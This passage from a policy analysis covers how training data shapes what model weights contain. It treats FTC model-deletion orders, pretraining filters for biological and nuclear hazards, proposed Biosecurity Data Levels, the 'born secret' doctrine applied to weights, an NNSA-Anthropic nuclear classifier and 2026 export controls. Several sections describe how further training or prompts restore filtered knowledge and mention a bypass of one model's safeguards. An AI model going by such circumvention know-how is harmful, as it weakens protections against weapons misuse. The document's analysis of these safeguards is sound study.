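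Unlearning has limited use, but staff could apply it on the day they discover the spill to make an accidental leak less likely while they prepare a replacement model. They should keep the old file marked Top Secret until they destroy it.

### Orders to delete models

Governments have already made companies destroy models because of the data used to develop them. On 11 January 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a settlement with Everalbum, the developer of a photo storage app. The FTC said Everalbum had used customers' photos for facial recognition without proper consent. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the company had 90 days to delete any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part using" the data, and it confirmed in January 2022 that it had done so. The order also covered face embeddings, the numerical descriptions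 of faces that the company had derived from the photos (World Privacy Forum). Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), called the deletion of models a powerful new enforcement tool.

In March 2022 the FTC settled with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo over an app that collected children's data. The companies paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data and any models built from it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) says the use of models was not the real issue. Mintz lists later settlements with similar terms for Edmodo, an education company, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

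These orders apply a strict form of the inheritance rule. A company must delete a model it developed even "in part" from a single photo, and the FTC doesn't have to show that anyone could recover the photo from the model. The orders seem at first to be a strong precedent for marking the office's whole file Top Secret because of one report.

The reason behind them is different, though. The FTC wanted to stop a company from profiting by data it had no right to use. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", in a statement quoted by Gesser, Rubin and Gressel. In an earlier case against Google and YouTube over children's data, the FTC let the companies keep their algorithms, as Weil (2021) points out, and Chopra welcomed the Everalbum order as a correction. The FTC's reasoning did not depend on whether a model could reproduce a child's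 data or a customer's face. It is closer to the argument for restricting how an agency uses Americans' private messages, which holds even if the model has memorised none of them.

An office that trains on a wrongly marked report has usually made an honest mistake and gained nothing from it. If its model can't reveal the report, destroying the model doesn't take away an unfair advantage. The settlements are better evidence that a government can set a deadline for deleting a model and that a company can meet it. Everalbum could comply because it controlled its models, but a company that had already published its weights couldn't delete the copies other people had downloaded.

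## Keeping hazardous biology data out of training

A developer that never trains on a dangerous document doesn't have to remove it from the weights later. If a model's hazardous abilities come from particular data, leaving out that data should prevent them, and an official could judge the weights from a list of the training data. Researchers have tested this idea on biology, with language models and with models trained directly on genetic sequences.

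### Language models without the hazardous papers

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary web text and others on the same text without documents related to biological weapons. The researchers came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

The filter has two stages. First, a program searches each document for terms typical of papers on hazardous biology. About 92% of documents contain too few of these terms to need review and go straight into the training set. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes those it rates as hazardous. Running the filter took less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

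The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For the main phase of training, they left out every document that the keyword search had flagged, about 8.4% of the total, from the data for both of their main filtered models. For only one of the two, they used the classifier to put harmless documents back in a shorter final phase.

When hazardous documents are rare, it is hard to avoid removing many harmless ones too. Suppose a collection of 500 million documents contains 50,000 hazardous ones, and a classifier correctly labels 99% of each kind. It catches 49,500 hazardous documents and misses 500. It also removes about 5 million harmless ones, roughly 100 for each hazardous document it catches.

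Even so, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense. To measure hazardous knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues used the biology questions from WMDP, a benchmark that researchers also use to test unlearning. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% expected from guessing, so part of any WMDP score may reflect skill at taking tests. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder version, the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance.

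The filtered models also resisted learning the missing material during up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related text. This was more than ten times as much training as models could withstand when the researchers had suppressed their knowledge after training. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid the suppression but made no difference to the filtered models.

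O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 300 million tokens a large amount. It is about 0.05% of the 550 billion tokens the models were originally trained on, and anyone able to start such training could afford to continue it. They suspect that an adversary would find it harder to get good hazardous text than to pay for computing.

Filtering keeps a model from learning hazardous facts in training, but the model can still use those facts if they are supplied in its prompt. Filtered models answered questions well when the researchers included a paper's abstract that contained the answer. Suppressing knowledge after training helped with this problem, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood every attack the researchers tried.

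A company that keeps its weights private can benefit from the same weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could store hazardous knowledge in a separate database that the model consults only for trusted users. The intelligence office in the earlier example could use retrieval the same way.

The removed documents are hazardous as a set. Each was on the public web, but together they form a ready-made collection on the most sensitive parts of biology, and O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish it. The same concern underlies classification by compilation.

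### Newer tests of filtering

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). Filtering lowered the model's score on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's lead over guessing shrank by a third. They found no significant loss in general knowledge, prose or code.

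That is a much weaker effect than in *Deep Ignorance*, and the choice of classifier may be part of the reason. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers using examples of harmful and harmless text written by an AI model. The most accurate one needed too much compute to run on the whole training set. When they used it to recheck documents that a less compute-intensive classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the AI-written examples. They did not test whether further training would restore the missing knowledge, leaving that for later work.

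Outsiders can rarely tell how thoroughly a company has filtered its training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers often don't document how much data they removed. OpenAI has disclosed that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from an open-weight model's training data, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). But Stella Biderman, who helped write *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the leading companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. An official who wanted to classify a commercial model based on its training data would first need the company to reveal what the data were.

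In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They removed medical words and phrases from the training data but kept the rest of each document. Their largest model predicted medical writing only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth as much computing. When they removed whole documents instead, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth as much. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models, which is encouraging because the models that worry governments are far larger than these.

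Removing single words works better than removing whole documents, partly because useful fragments turn up in unrelated ones. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some French from stray phrases in English web pages. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep such pages or discard a lot of harmless text with them.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering medical content out of training data word by word made it easier to teach a model to refuse medical questions, even though a model that knows nothing about a subject might be expected to recognise it less well. After both models were trained to refuse medical questions, the filtered model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without noticeably more refusals elsewhere. A model filtered by document did worse, and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

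The evidence on durability is mixed. *DETER*, which also used medicine as a stand-in, found that filtering alone made relearning harder, but only a little in absolute terms. UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (October 2026) tested protein models, which are smaller than leading language models and usually open-weight. It concludes that filtering was effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against further training. The institute adds that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing their weights, and its result weakens that argument.

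O'Brien and colleagues offer a plausible explanation of when filtering works. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so removing them leaves a gap in what the model knows. A tendency such as writing abusive text needs no precise knowledge, and other researchers who filtered out toxic text sometimes got models that were easier to misuse. By the same reasoning, filtering should work well on an unusual laboratory result that few papers report, and badly on anything a capable model could work out from textbooks.

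Nobody knows how much dangerous biology falls into the second group. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from the harmless data left after filtering. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that leaving out hazardous data cannot by itself guarantee tamper resistance, because safe data can support the same task. It also questions whether missing information alone explains the durability that O'Brien and colleagues measured. A developer's statement that it trained on nothing hazardous is therefore useful evidence, but it doesn't replace testing what the model can do.

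### The viruses missing from Evo 2

Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute and its partners, learns from DNA much as a language model learns from text, by predicting the next letter of a sequence. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe training its larger version, which has 40 billion weights, on 9.3 trillion letters from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. They left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals and plants). Euronews (2026) quotes the team as saying the aim was to "preempt the use of Evo for the development of bioweapons".

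Evo 2's developers checked that excluding the virus data had worked. The model was poor at predicting the sequences of the excluded viruses. For proteins from viruses that infect humans, its scores for mutations did not correlate with laboratory measurements of how well the mutated proteins worked. The developers then published the weights, the code and the training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work found further training could restore some of the missing ability.

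The exclusion hinders legitimate research because it covers every virus that infects organisms with nucleated cells, including viruses of crops and livestock. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, which presents a model for virologists, lists biosafety concerns among the reasons models such as Evo have been of limited use in virology.

Other developers have made different choices. *Protein Set Transformer* notes that the open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without viral sequences, while the website for AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, blocks requests about certain viral proteins. Protein Set Transformer is itself a model trained on viruses, and its developers judged the risk low, partly because only 0.2% of those viruses infect humans. A strict inheritance rule would restrict the whole model because of that 0.2%, regardless of what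 it could do.

Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, attributes the inconsistency to a lack of expert guidance on which data are dangerous. Pannu says developers who want to be careful have to make "their best guess".

### Biosecurity Data Levels

Pannu is among the researchers who want to replace such guesses with a common scale. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which grade pathogen data by what an AI model could learn from them. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, makes the case more briefly and cites a call by more than 100 researchers to prevent harmful uses of biological AI.

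| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who could use the data |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biology | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users under managed access, with logs |
| BDL-2 | Traits, such as host range, of virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with verified identities |
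| BDL-3 | Traits, such as transmissibility, of virus families likely to infect humans | Users with approval for a specific purpose |
| BDL-4 | What makes some variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than the known natural forms | Users who pass screening in advance |

The main argument for controlling data is that it is harder to obtain than the other ingredients of a model. Computing power and programming skill are widely available, but measuring how a virus behaves takes a laboratory, money and expertise. Bloomfield and colleagues also argue that data controls could make it safer to publish weights, because fewer people would have the data needed to retrain a filtered model. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues see obtaining good hazardous text as an adversary's main difficulty.

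The levels would apply only to new data. Sequences that are already public would stay public, which avoids disrupting existing research or trying in vain to recall files copied around the world. But the scheme can therefore do little about abilities that models can learn from today's public databases.

Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would grade their own data before collecting them, and a committee would review the grade by a fixed deadline. Scientists who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. The board's rules would work much like the Pentagon's classification guides, but they would also bind private laboratories and universities that receive no government funding.

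Bloomfield and colleagues want rules that leave little room for personal judgement. They criticise existing research policy for requiring scientists to judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious. But their own levels cover data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things, which may be even harder to predict. They acknowledge that the categories are preliminary and leave the board to specify virus families, types of data and quantities.

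### Objections from open science

Supporters of open data worry most about delay in an emergency. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, argues that this exception would be hardest to apply when scientists needed it most. The first genome of the new coronavirus became public on 10 January 2020, before anyone knew a pandemic would follow. Moderna and BioNTech were using early data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

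Under the proposed levels, much of the research on how the virus entered cells and escaped antibodies might have fallen into BDL-3 or BDL-4. An expert panel would have had to release it within days, on very little evidence, and perhaps before its first meeting. The essay otherwise supports the proposal but argues for an exception that would not require a committee decision. The board could meet this objection by setting a trigger in advance, such as confirmed spread between people, but this would open the data to everyone at a moment when misuse could also do great harm.

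Restrictions would also add to existing barriers. Judd's *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (2026) says that American biological data is highly siloed and that this harms both science and national security, though the memo itself proposes a form of managed access. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) says that developers who want to exclude dangerous knowledge mostly have to drop large amounts of data, whereas the most competitive AI systems use all the data available. The US government is also pushing for more data. Its Genesis Mission aims to train AI on massive scientific datasets, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

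The proposal answers part of this by restricting so little data that most biologists would never handle anything above BDL-0. But narrow controls work only if the dangerous abilities depend on a narrow set of data, and Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, considers it unresolved how broad the controls must be. If models can gain the same abilities from ordinary biology data, regulators would have to restrict far more of it to have any effect, which would hinder science more.

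Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their levels assume a model's abilities stay close to the information in its data. In particular, the levels assume that measurements of how viruses behave add something that sequences alone do not. But they note that several models already predict how well viruses will thrive from sequences alone. They say the framework would need revision if models can generalise that well from limited kinds of data.

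### Models trained on restricted data

Researchers would work with BDL-3 and BDL-4 data inside trusted research environments, secure computing facilities where they run their programs on the data and take away only results that have passed a check. Health researchers in England already study patients' records this way. For models trained inside such a facility, Bloomfield and colleagues would require measures to stop people extracting the training data and would bar the export of raw weights trained on "high-hazard content".

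This is the inheritance rule, at least for the most dangerous data. But the proposal also mentions safety evaluations that developers must complete before a model leaves the facility, which suggests that some models could leave after passing them. It does not specify which models would qualify. It also has no comparable ban on exporting weights for the two lower restricted levels.

NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) instead proposes controlling access to the models themselves, with stricter controls for riskier ones. Training data still matter because NTI rates a model as high-risk partly based on the pathogen data it was trained on, according to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), which compares the two schemes.

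Suppose a university trains one model on a small BDL-4 dataset and another only on public sequences. In tests, the first predicts dangerous traits no better than a model anyone can download, while the second predicts them very well. A rule based only on training data would keep the first model in the secure facility and let the university publish the second online. A rule based only on capability would reverse both decisions, but it would depend entirely on the quality of the tests, and it might allow the release of weights from which someone could extract the BDL-4 data.

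The university should therefore provisionally mark the weights at the same level as their training data. The weak model should stay in the facility until tests show that its abilities are ordinary and that no one could realistically recover the restricted data from it. The strong model also needs a capability test before release, because training only on unrestricted data doesn't prove that a model is safe. *DETER* and AISI's protein results suggest that this test should measure what the model can do after further training.

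Such tests are harder for outsiders when a company or government keeps its training data secret. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that inaccessible datasets leave outsiders unsure what a model can do. A regulator could reduce that uncertainty by requiring developers to report the data levels used in training, without publishing the data itself. Evaluators would then know which abilities to look for.

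## Nuclear weapons information in models trained on public data

A model trained only on public virus sequences may be dangerous enough to restrict, but American law has no category of biological information that is secret regardless of its source. The closest statutes ban biological weapons themselves, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* finds no precedent for using them to stop the release of a technology that other people might misuse. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, however, a nuclear weapon design can be secret even if the person who worked it out never saw a classified document. If a language model pieces one together from physics papers and old news reports, its weights might be secret, but the inheritance rule would leave them unmarked because nothing in the training data was secret.

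### Secret from the moment of creation

The Act calls the information it protects Restricted Data. The term covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as enriched uranium, and on the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes data the government has declassified.

Under Executive Order 13526, information becomes classified when an official decides that it needs protection. Restricted Data requires no such decision. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* (Quist, 2002) explains that information meeting the definition of Restricted Data is "born classified", even if it doesn't belong to the government. A private researcher without a clearance could create Restricted Data and then not be allowed to keep it.

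The doctrine dates from the first Atomic Energy Act, passed in 1946, and owes much to the war. In 1940 American physicists chose not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it. Congress assumed that the next discovery might matter as much and that the government would need to control it immediately, whoever made it.

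The Energy Department's current rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), are less automatic than the word "born" suggests. New information that fits the definition is presumed classified until the department's director of classification decides whether it should be. The director considers whether experts already know it, whether it would help another country or terrorists build a weapon, and whether publishing it would benefit the public. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the director must not classify it.

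Only the energy secretary or deputy secretary can classify information that a private party generates without a government contract as Restricted Data, and the decision must be in writing. According to Quist, a secretary first used this rule in June 2001, for a way of separating isotopes with lasers. A company that trained a model on public web pages could therefore argue that its weights contain no Restricted Data until one of these officials decides in writing that they do. A court might disagree, because the Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data doesn't require such a decision.

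The nuclear rules suit weights better than the executive order does in some respects. They define classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. They also let the director classify a large collection of unclassified items if its selection or completeness adds enough value. The order has a similar clause, but the nuclear rules add that staff never portion-mark such a collection, which would be impossible with a weights file.

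A combination of public facts can be secret. Suppose a hypothetical device requires ten design decisions, and the open literature describes four options for each. Only one of the 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations works. Every option is public, but the working combination is secret, and specifying it takes log₂ 1,048,576 = 20 bits. A model that favours the right option for each decision therefore contains the secret.

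### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the government used the Act against *The Progressive*, a magazine based in Madison, Wisconsin. The magazine planned to publish "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland. He had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and gathered public information on how a hydrogen bomb works. In February the managing editor sent the article to the department and asked it to check the technical details. The department answered that a significant portion was Secret Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine said it would publish anyway, and the government sued.

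In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, granted a preliminary injunction, which barred the magazine from publishing the article until the court could decide the whole case. The magazine argued that any diligent reader could find the same information. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, accepted that some of it had appeared in scattered sources, but found that the article also contained concepts vital to the hydrogen bomb that were not public. He thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people, but it could still help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys". He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would damage press freedom, while wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war.

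The information came out anyway. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator identifying published sources that revealed the secret. The department classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it, according to Middle Tennessee State University. Another newspaper then published a letter from Charles Hansen, a private citizen, that disclosed the secret, and the government abandoned its case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records that the case was dismissed on 1 October. *The Progressive* published the article in November.

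The case is a weak precedent. It is one trial judge's preliminary ruling, which binds no other court, and no appeals court ever decided whether the Act can lawfully cover information that a private person compiled. In 2002, Quist knew of no other lawsuit over Restricted Data against a private party that refused to comply.

Warren didn't hold that a collection of purely public facts can be Restricted Data. The government had argued that the danger lay in bringing certain concepts together for the first time, but he relied on a finding that some of the concepts were unpublished. The Argonne letter casts doubt on that finding.

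One passage, in which the judge mentions the physicist G. I. Taylor, bears on language models. Taylor calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. On this view, someone with enough skill can turn public material into knowledge that its other readers don't have. Morland needed expertise to ask the right questions and tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones. A capable model could do this for anyone who has a copy of it.

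### Open weights and filtered models

Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that an open-weight model might be born secret if its weights hold nuclear information that the public can retrieve. If the developer can prevent the model from communicating the information, perhaps only the outputs would be secret. That condition favours closed models, because a company can filter its own servers' answers, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can run them without a filter.

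This distinction fits the Act's criminal provisions, which punish people for communicating Restricted Data. A developer that publishes weights communicates everything in them, while one that keeps them private communicates only the answers it allows users to see.

A model's filter is a poor guide to how the weights should be marked, because it is a separate program and the weights are the same with or without it. If the weights contain a weapon design, they are classified matter under the Department of Energy's definition, just as a blueprint is still classified when it's locked in a safe. An effective filter is a good reason to let the public query a model, but not to mark the weights at a lower level.

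Zhang and Henderson also suggest that "perhaps just those weights" attributable to the nuclear information would be secret. Nobody knows how to identify those weights reliably. The 20 bits in the invented example might be spread over millions of weights that also encode ordinary physics. Deleting some of those weights might hide the information without removing it, as often happens in unlearning experiments.

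A model may also be able to work out a secret it never stored. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information, and Zhang and Henderson say the government classified his work. They expect models to approach the Act's limits as they become nearly as capable as such a student. The leading models have since passed that level. Zhang and Henderson also want the government to test AI systems that could reconstruct nuclear secrets by doing their own research.

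If a model works out a design over hours of calculation, the secret may not exist until the model writes it down. Treating the weights as Restricted Data would then be like classifying Taylor because he could interpret a photograph. The Act covers data, not the ability to produce it. Controlling such a model requires a rule based on what it can do, perhaps enforced through licences.

Testers could ask the model to answer immediately, with no room for working. A correct answer would suggest that the weights store the information, while success only after long calculation would suggest that the model derives it. But if the developer trains its next model on the first model's answers, the new weights may store what the first model had to derive.

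### What the developer has to know

The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* sets out two offences. Someone who communicates the data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. Someone who only has "reason to believe" the data will be used that way faces up to ten years. A developer who releases an open-weight model containing a weapon design would commit neither offence without such intent or reason to believe. Acquiring Restricted Data is a separate offence that requires the same intent, so a student who downloads the model for homework wouldn't commit it.

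Zhang and Henderson think "reason to believe" could be easy to prove. They read Warren as inferring the magazine's state of mind from the danger of the article. On that approach, a company's public warning that its models might soon help people build nuclear weapons would be evidence against the company.

That reading leaves out what the magazine had been told. Before the lawsuit, the department's general counsel told the editors by phone, and another official told them in person, that their article contained Restricted Data and that publishing it would help other countries. A general warning about future models doesn't give a company reason to believe that a particular file contains a particular design.

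A developer warned by government testers that its model contains nuclear secrets would be in the magazine's position. This discourages testing, because a developer that never asks for a test may be legally safer than one that does. Requiring tests of the most capable models before their weights are published would remove that advantage.

Some developers face a stricter rule. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* covers present and former contractors of any federal agency, and their employees. They commit an offence if they knowingly communicate Restricted Data to someone with no right to it, and know or have reason to believe that it is Restricted Data, whether or not they expect harm. Companies that supply models to the Pentagon are contractors, so the rule could apply to them even when they publish a model trained entirely on public text.

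### Free speech

American courts presume that a prior restraint, an order that stops publication in advance, is unconstitutional. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They rely on *Bernstein*, a 1990s dispute over an encryption program. In their account, the appeals court denied protection to code that only instructs a machine, because it doesn't communicate with people. A list of billions of weights is at least as unreadable as machine code. The *Bernstein* decision is not binding, however, and Mark and Scher say the law on software remains unsettled.

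If they are right, the government could block a model more easily than a magazine article. But the government would have to argue both that the weights disclose a weapon design to the people who download them and that the weights communicate nothing to those people. Both claims could be true, since a machine can contain a secret without being speech. But a judge who accepted that the weights disclose a design might take the developer's free-speech argument more seriously.

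Another difficulty is that an order against a model would be much broader than Warren's injunction, blocking even its help with grammar and cancer research. The injunction covered only the technical portions of Morland's article, and Warren saw no reason the public needed those to debate nuclear policy. The government would also have to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm, in Mark and Scher's summary of the test. Publishing weights is irreversible. Whether the harm is direct and immediate would depend on how much more the model offers than the books in a university library, since the materials for a bomb are hard to get in either case.

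### A classifier for nuclear conversations

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, has worked with Anthropic since April 2024. Its staff spent a year testing the company's Claude models in a secure environment. The NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level the company's team could read.

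Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that labels conversations, and announced it on 21 August 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025). The company could not share users' conversations for privacy reasons, so it tested the classifier on more than 300 invented prompts (FedScoop, *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). The NNSA checked the labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

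These figures imply a test set unlike ordinary use. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so the share of harmful prompts was

(1 − 0.962) ÷ (1 − 0.948) = 0.038 ÷ 0.052, or about 73%.

If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and finding no false alarms among 80 is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of almost 4%. In real use, where harmful nuclear conversations are rare, the classifier wrongly flagged some discussions of news from the Middle East. A further step that reviews several flagged conversations together identified these discussions as harmless. The classifier also caught the company's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

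That result is useful to a company trying to detect misuse, but it falls short of the prevention that Zhang and Henderson have in mind. The classifier missed about one harmful prompt in 19, and Anthropic described it as an experimental addition that monitored a percentage of its traffic. It is also designed to detect worrying conversations rather than Restricted Data. It can flag a question about weapon design without anyone at the company knowing whether the model's answer is correct, so the company can't use it to decide how to mark the weights.

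### Checking against a secret reference

A developer that trained its model on public text can't check the model's answers against a correct weapon design, the way a hospital can check its model's answers against its own discharge letters, because the correct design is secret. When OpenAI assessed its deep research system in February 2025, it said that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data and that this limited what it could test. It said a full assessment would need the Energy Department. If a model produces a plausible design, a developer without access to classified designs can't tell whether it reveals secret information or is wrong.

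Hiring a physicist with a clearance doesn't solve this. The department's rules forbid people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the accuracy of suspected secrets in the open literature, because even a comment can give something away. In the invented example, twenty yes-or-no answers would identify the one working combination among 1,048,576, since each well-chosen question halves the number left. When *The Progressive* asked the department to check its article, the department declared parts of it secret, which strongly hinted that Morland was close to the truth.

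Developers can take some precautions without learning any secrets. The department's public rules list subjects it presumes to be Restricted Data, such as detailed designs and functional descriptions of nuclear explosives, and subjects it presumes to be unclassified, such as basic physics and civilian power reactors. A developer could use the lists to decide which documents to leave out of its training data, although such filtering would have the same limits as in biology.

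The check has to take place inside the government. Department staff could run the model in a secure facility, compare its answers with the real designs and give the developer a single verdict on the model, without saying which answers were right. They would have to test an open-weight model without filters and after further training. The developer could still learn a little from a verdict, especially by submitting many slightly different versions, so the department would need to limit resubmissions.

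The rules already contain part of such a process. Anyone who wants to publish matter that potentially contains Restricted Data must first submit it to the department for review, and until then must protect it at the highest classification level it might warrant. Read literally, this could require every developer of a large model to protect its weights in the same way, because any model that has learned enough physics might contain Restricted Data. The department could avoid that by publishing a threshold, perhaps a score on unclassified nuclear questions, above which developers must submit their weights. Zhang and Henderson call for clear thresholds of this kind. They point out that a few large laboratories may be able to settle such matters privately with officials, but smaller developers will need a published procedure.

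## Export controls on model weights

The Commerce Department has already tried a published threshold for weights, though it was based on computing rather than nuclear knowledge. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips, but it also controlled the weights of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. The law firm King & Spalding noted that the control did not cover closed models trained with less computing or any open-weight models. Exporters did not have to consider what data a model was trained on.

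Few models were that large. Training the model with 70 billion weights in the earlier retraining estimate would take about a sixteenth of the threshold amount of computing. A developer training on the same 15 trillion tokens of text would need a model with about 1.1 trillion weights to reach the threshold.

The intelligence office's model, with 7 billion weights, would fall far short. If its original developer also trained it on 15 trillion tokens, that training took about 6.3 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning on ten thousand Secret reports, the step that put secrets into the weights, added 4.2 × 10¹⁷, less than a millionth of the total.

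The rule barred exports of weights above the threshold to the most restricted group of countries, which included China, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The weights control never went into operation, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS formally repealed the rule only on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

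During those eighteen months, the regulations still contained an entry for model weights, but nobody enforced it. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk, a policy podcast, that he found it interesting that the Trump administration left that control unused and then imposed a new one by private letter.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

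The letter gave no details of the danger, and the two sides have described it very differently. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, Anthropic refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein (2026) presents his account alongside the company's in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Edward Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem.

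Anthropic replied that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The technique had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and the company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

Whoever is right about the facts, the stated ground concerns Fable's safeguards rather than its weights. A bypass of those safeguards is a reason to restrict who can query the model. If officials thought the weights themselves were too dangerous for foreigners to hold, the same reason applied before anyone found the bypass.

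The government relented in stages. In a letter on 26 June, after evaluating "diversion risks", Commerce let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that the letter also mentions a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on standards and releases, but gives no details. Commerce lifted the remaining controls four days later (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). On 1 July Anthropic began restoring Fable gradually and said that it could release Mythos to American organisations, in a statement published by MLex (2026). The statement also identifies the people who found the bypass as researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic.

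### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. BIS can send these letters without public notice or comment, and had used them before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this letter's legal citations odd. The regulation Commerce cited deals with military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet the order covered foreigners from every country. Commerce also did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

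Commerce also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of the House of Representatives asked whether the department had followed the statute's consultation and public notice requirements, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

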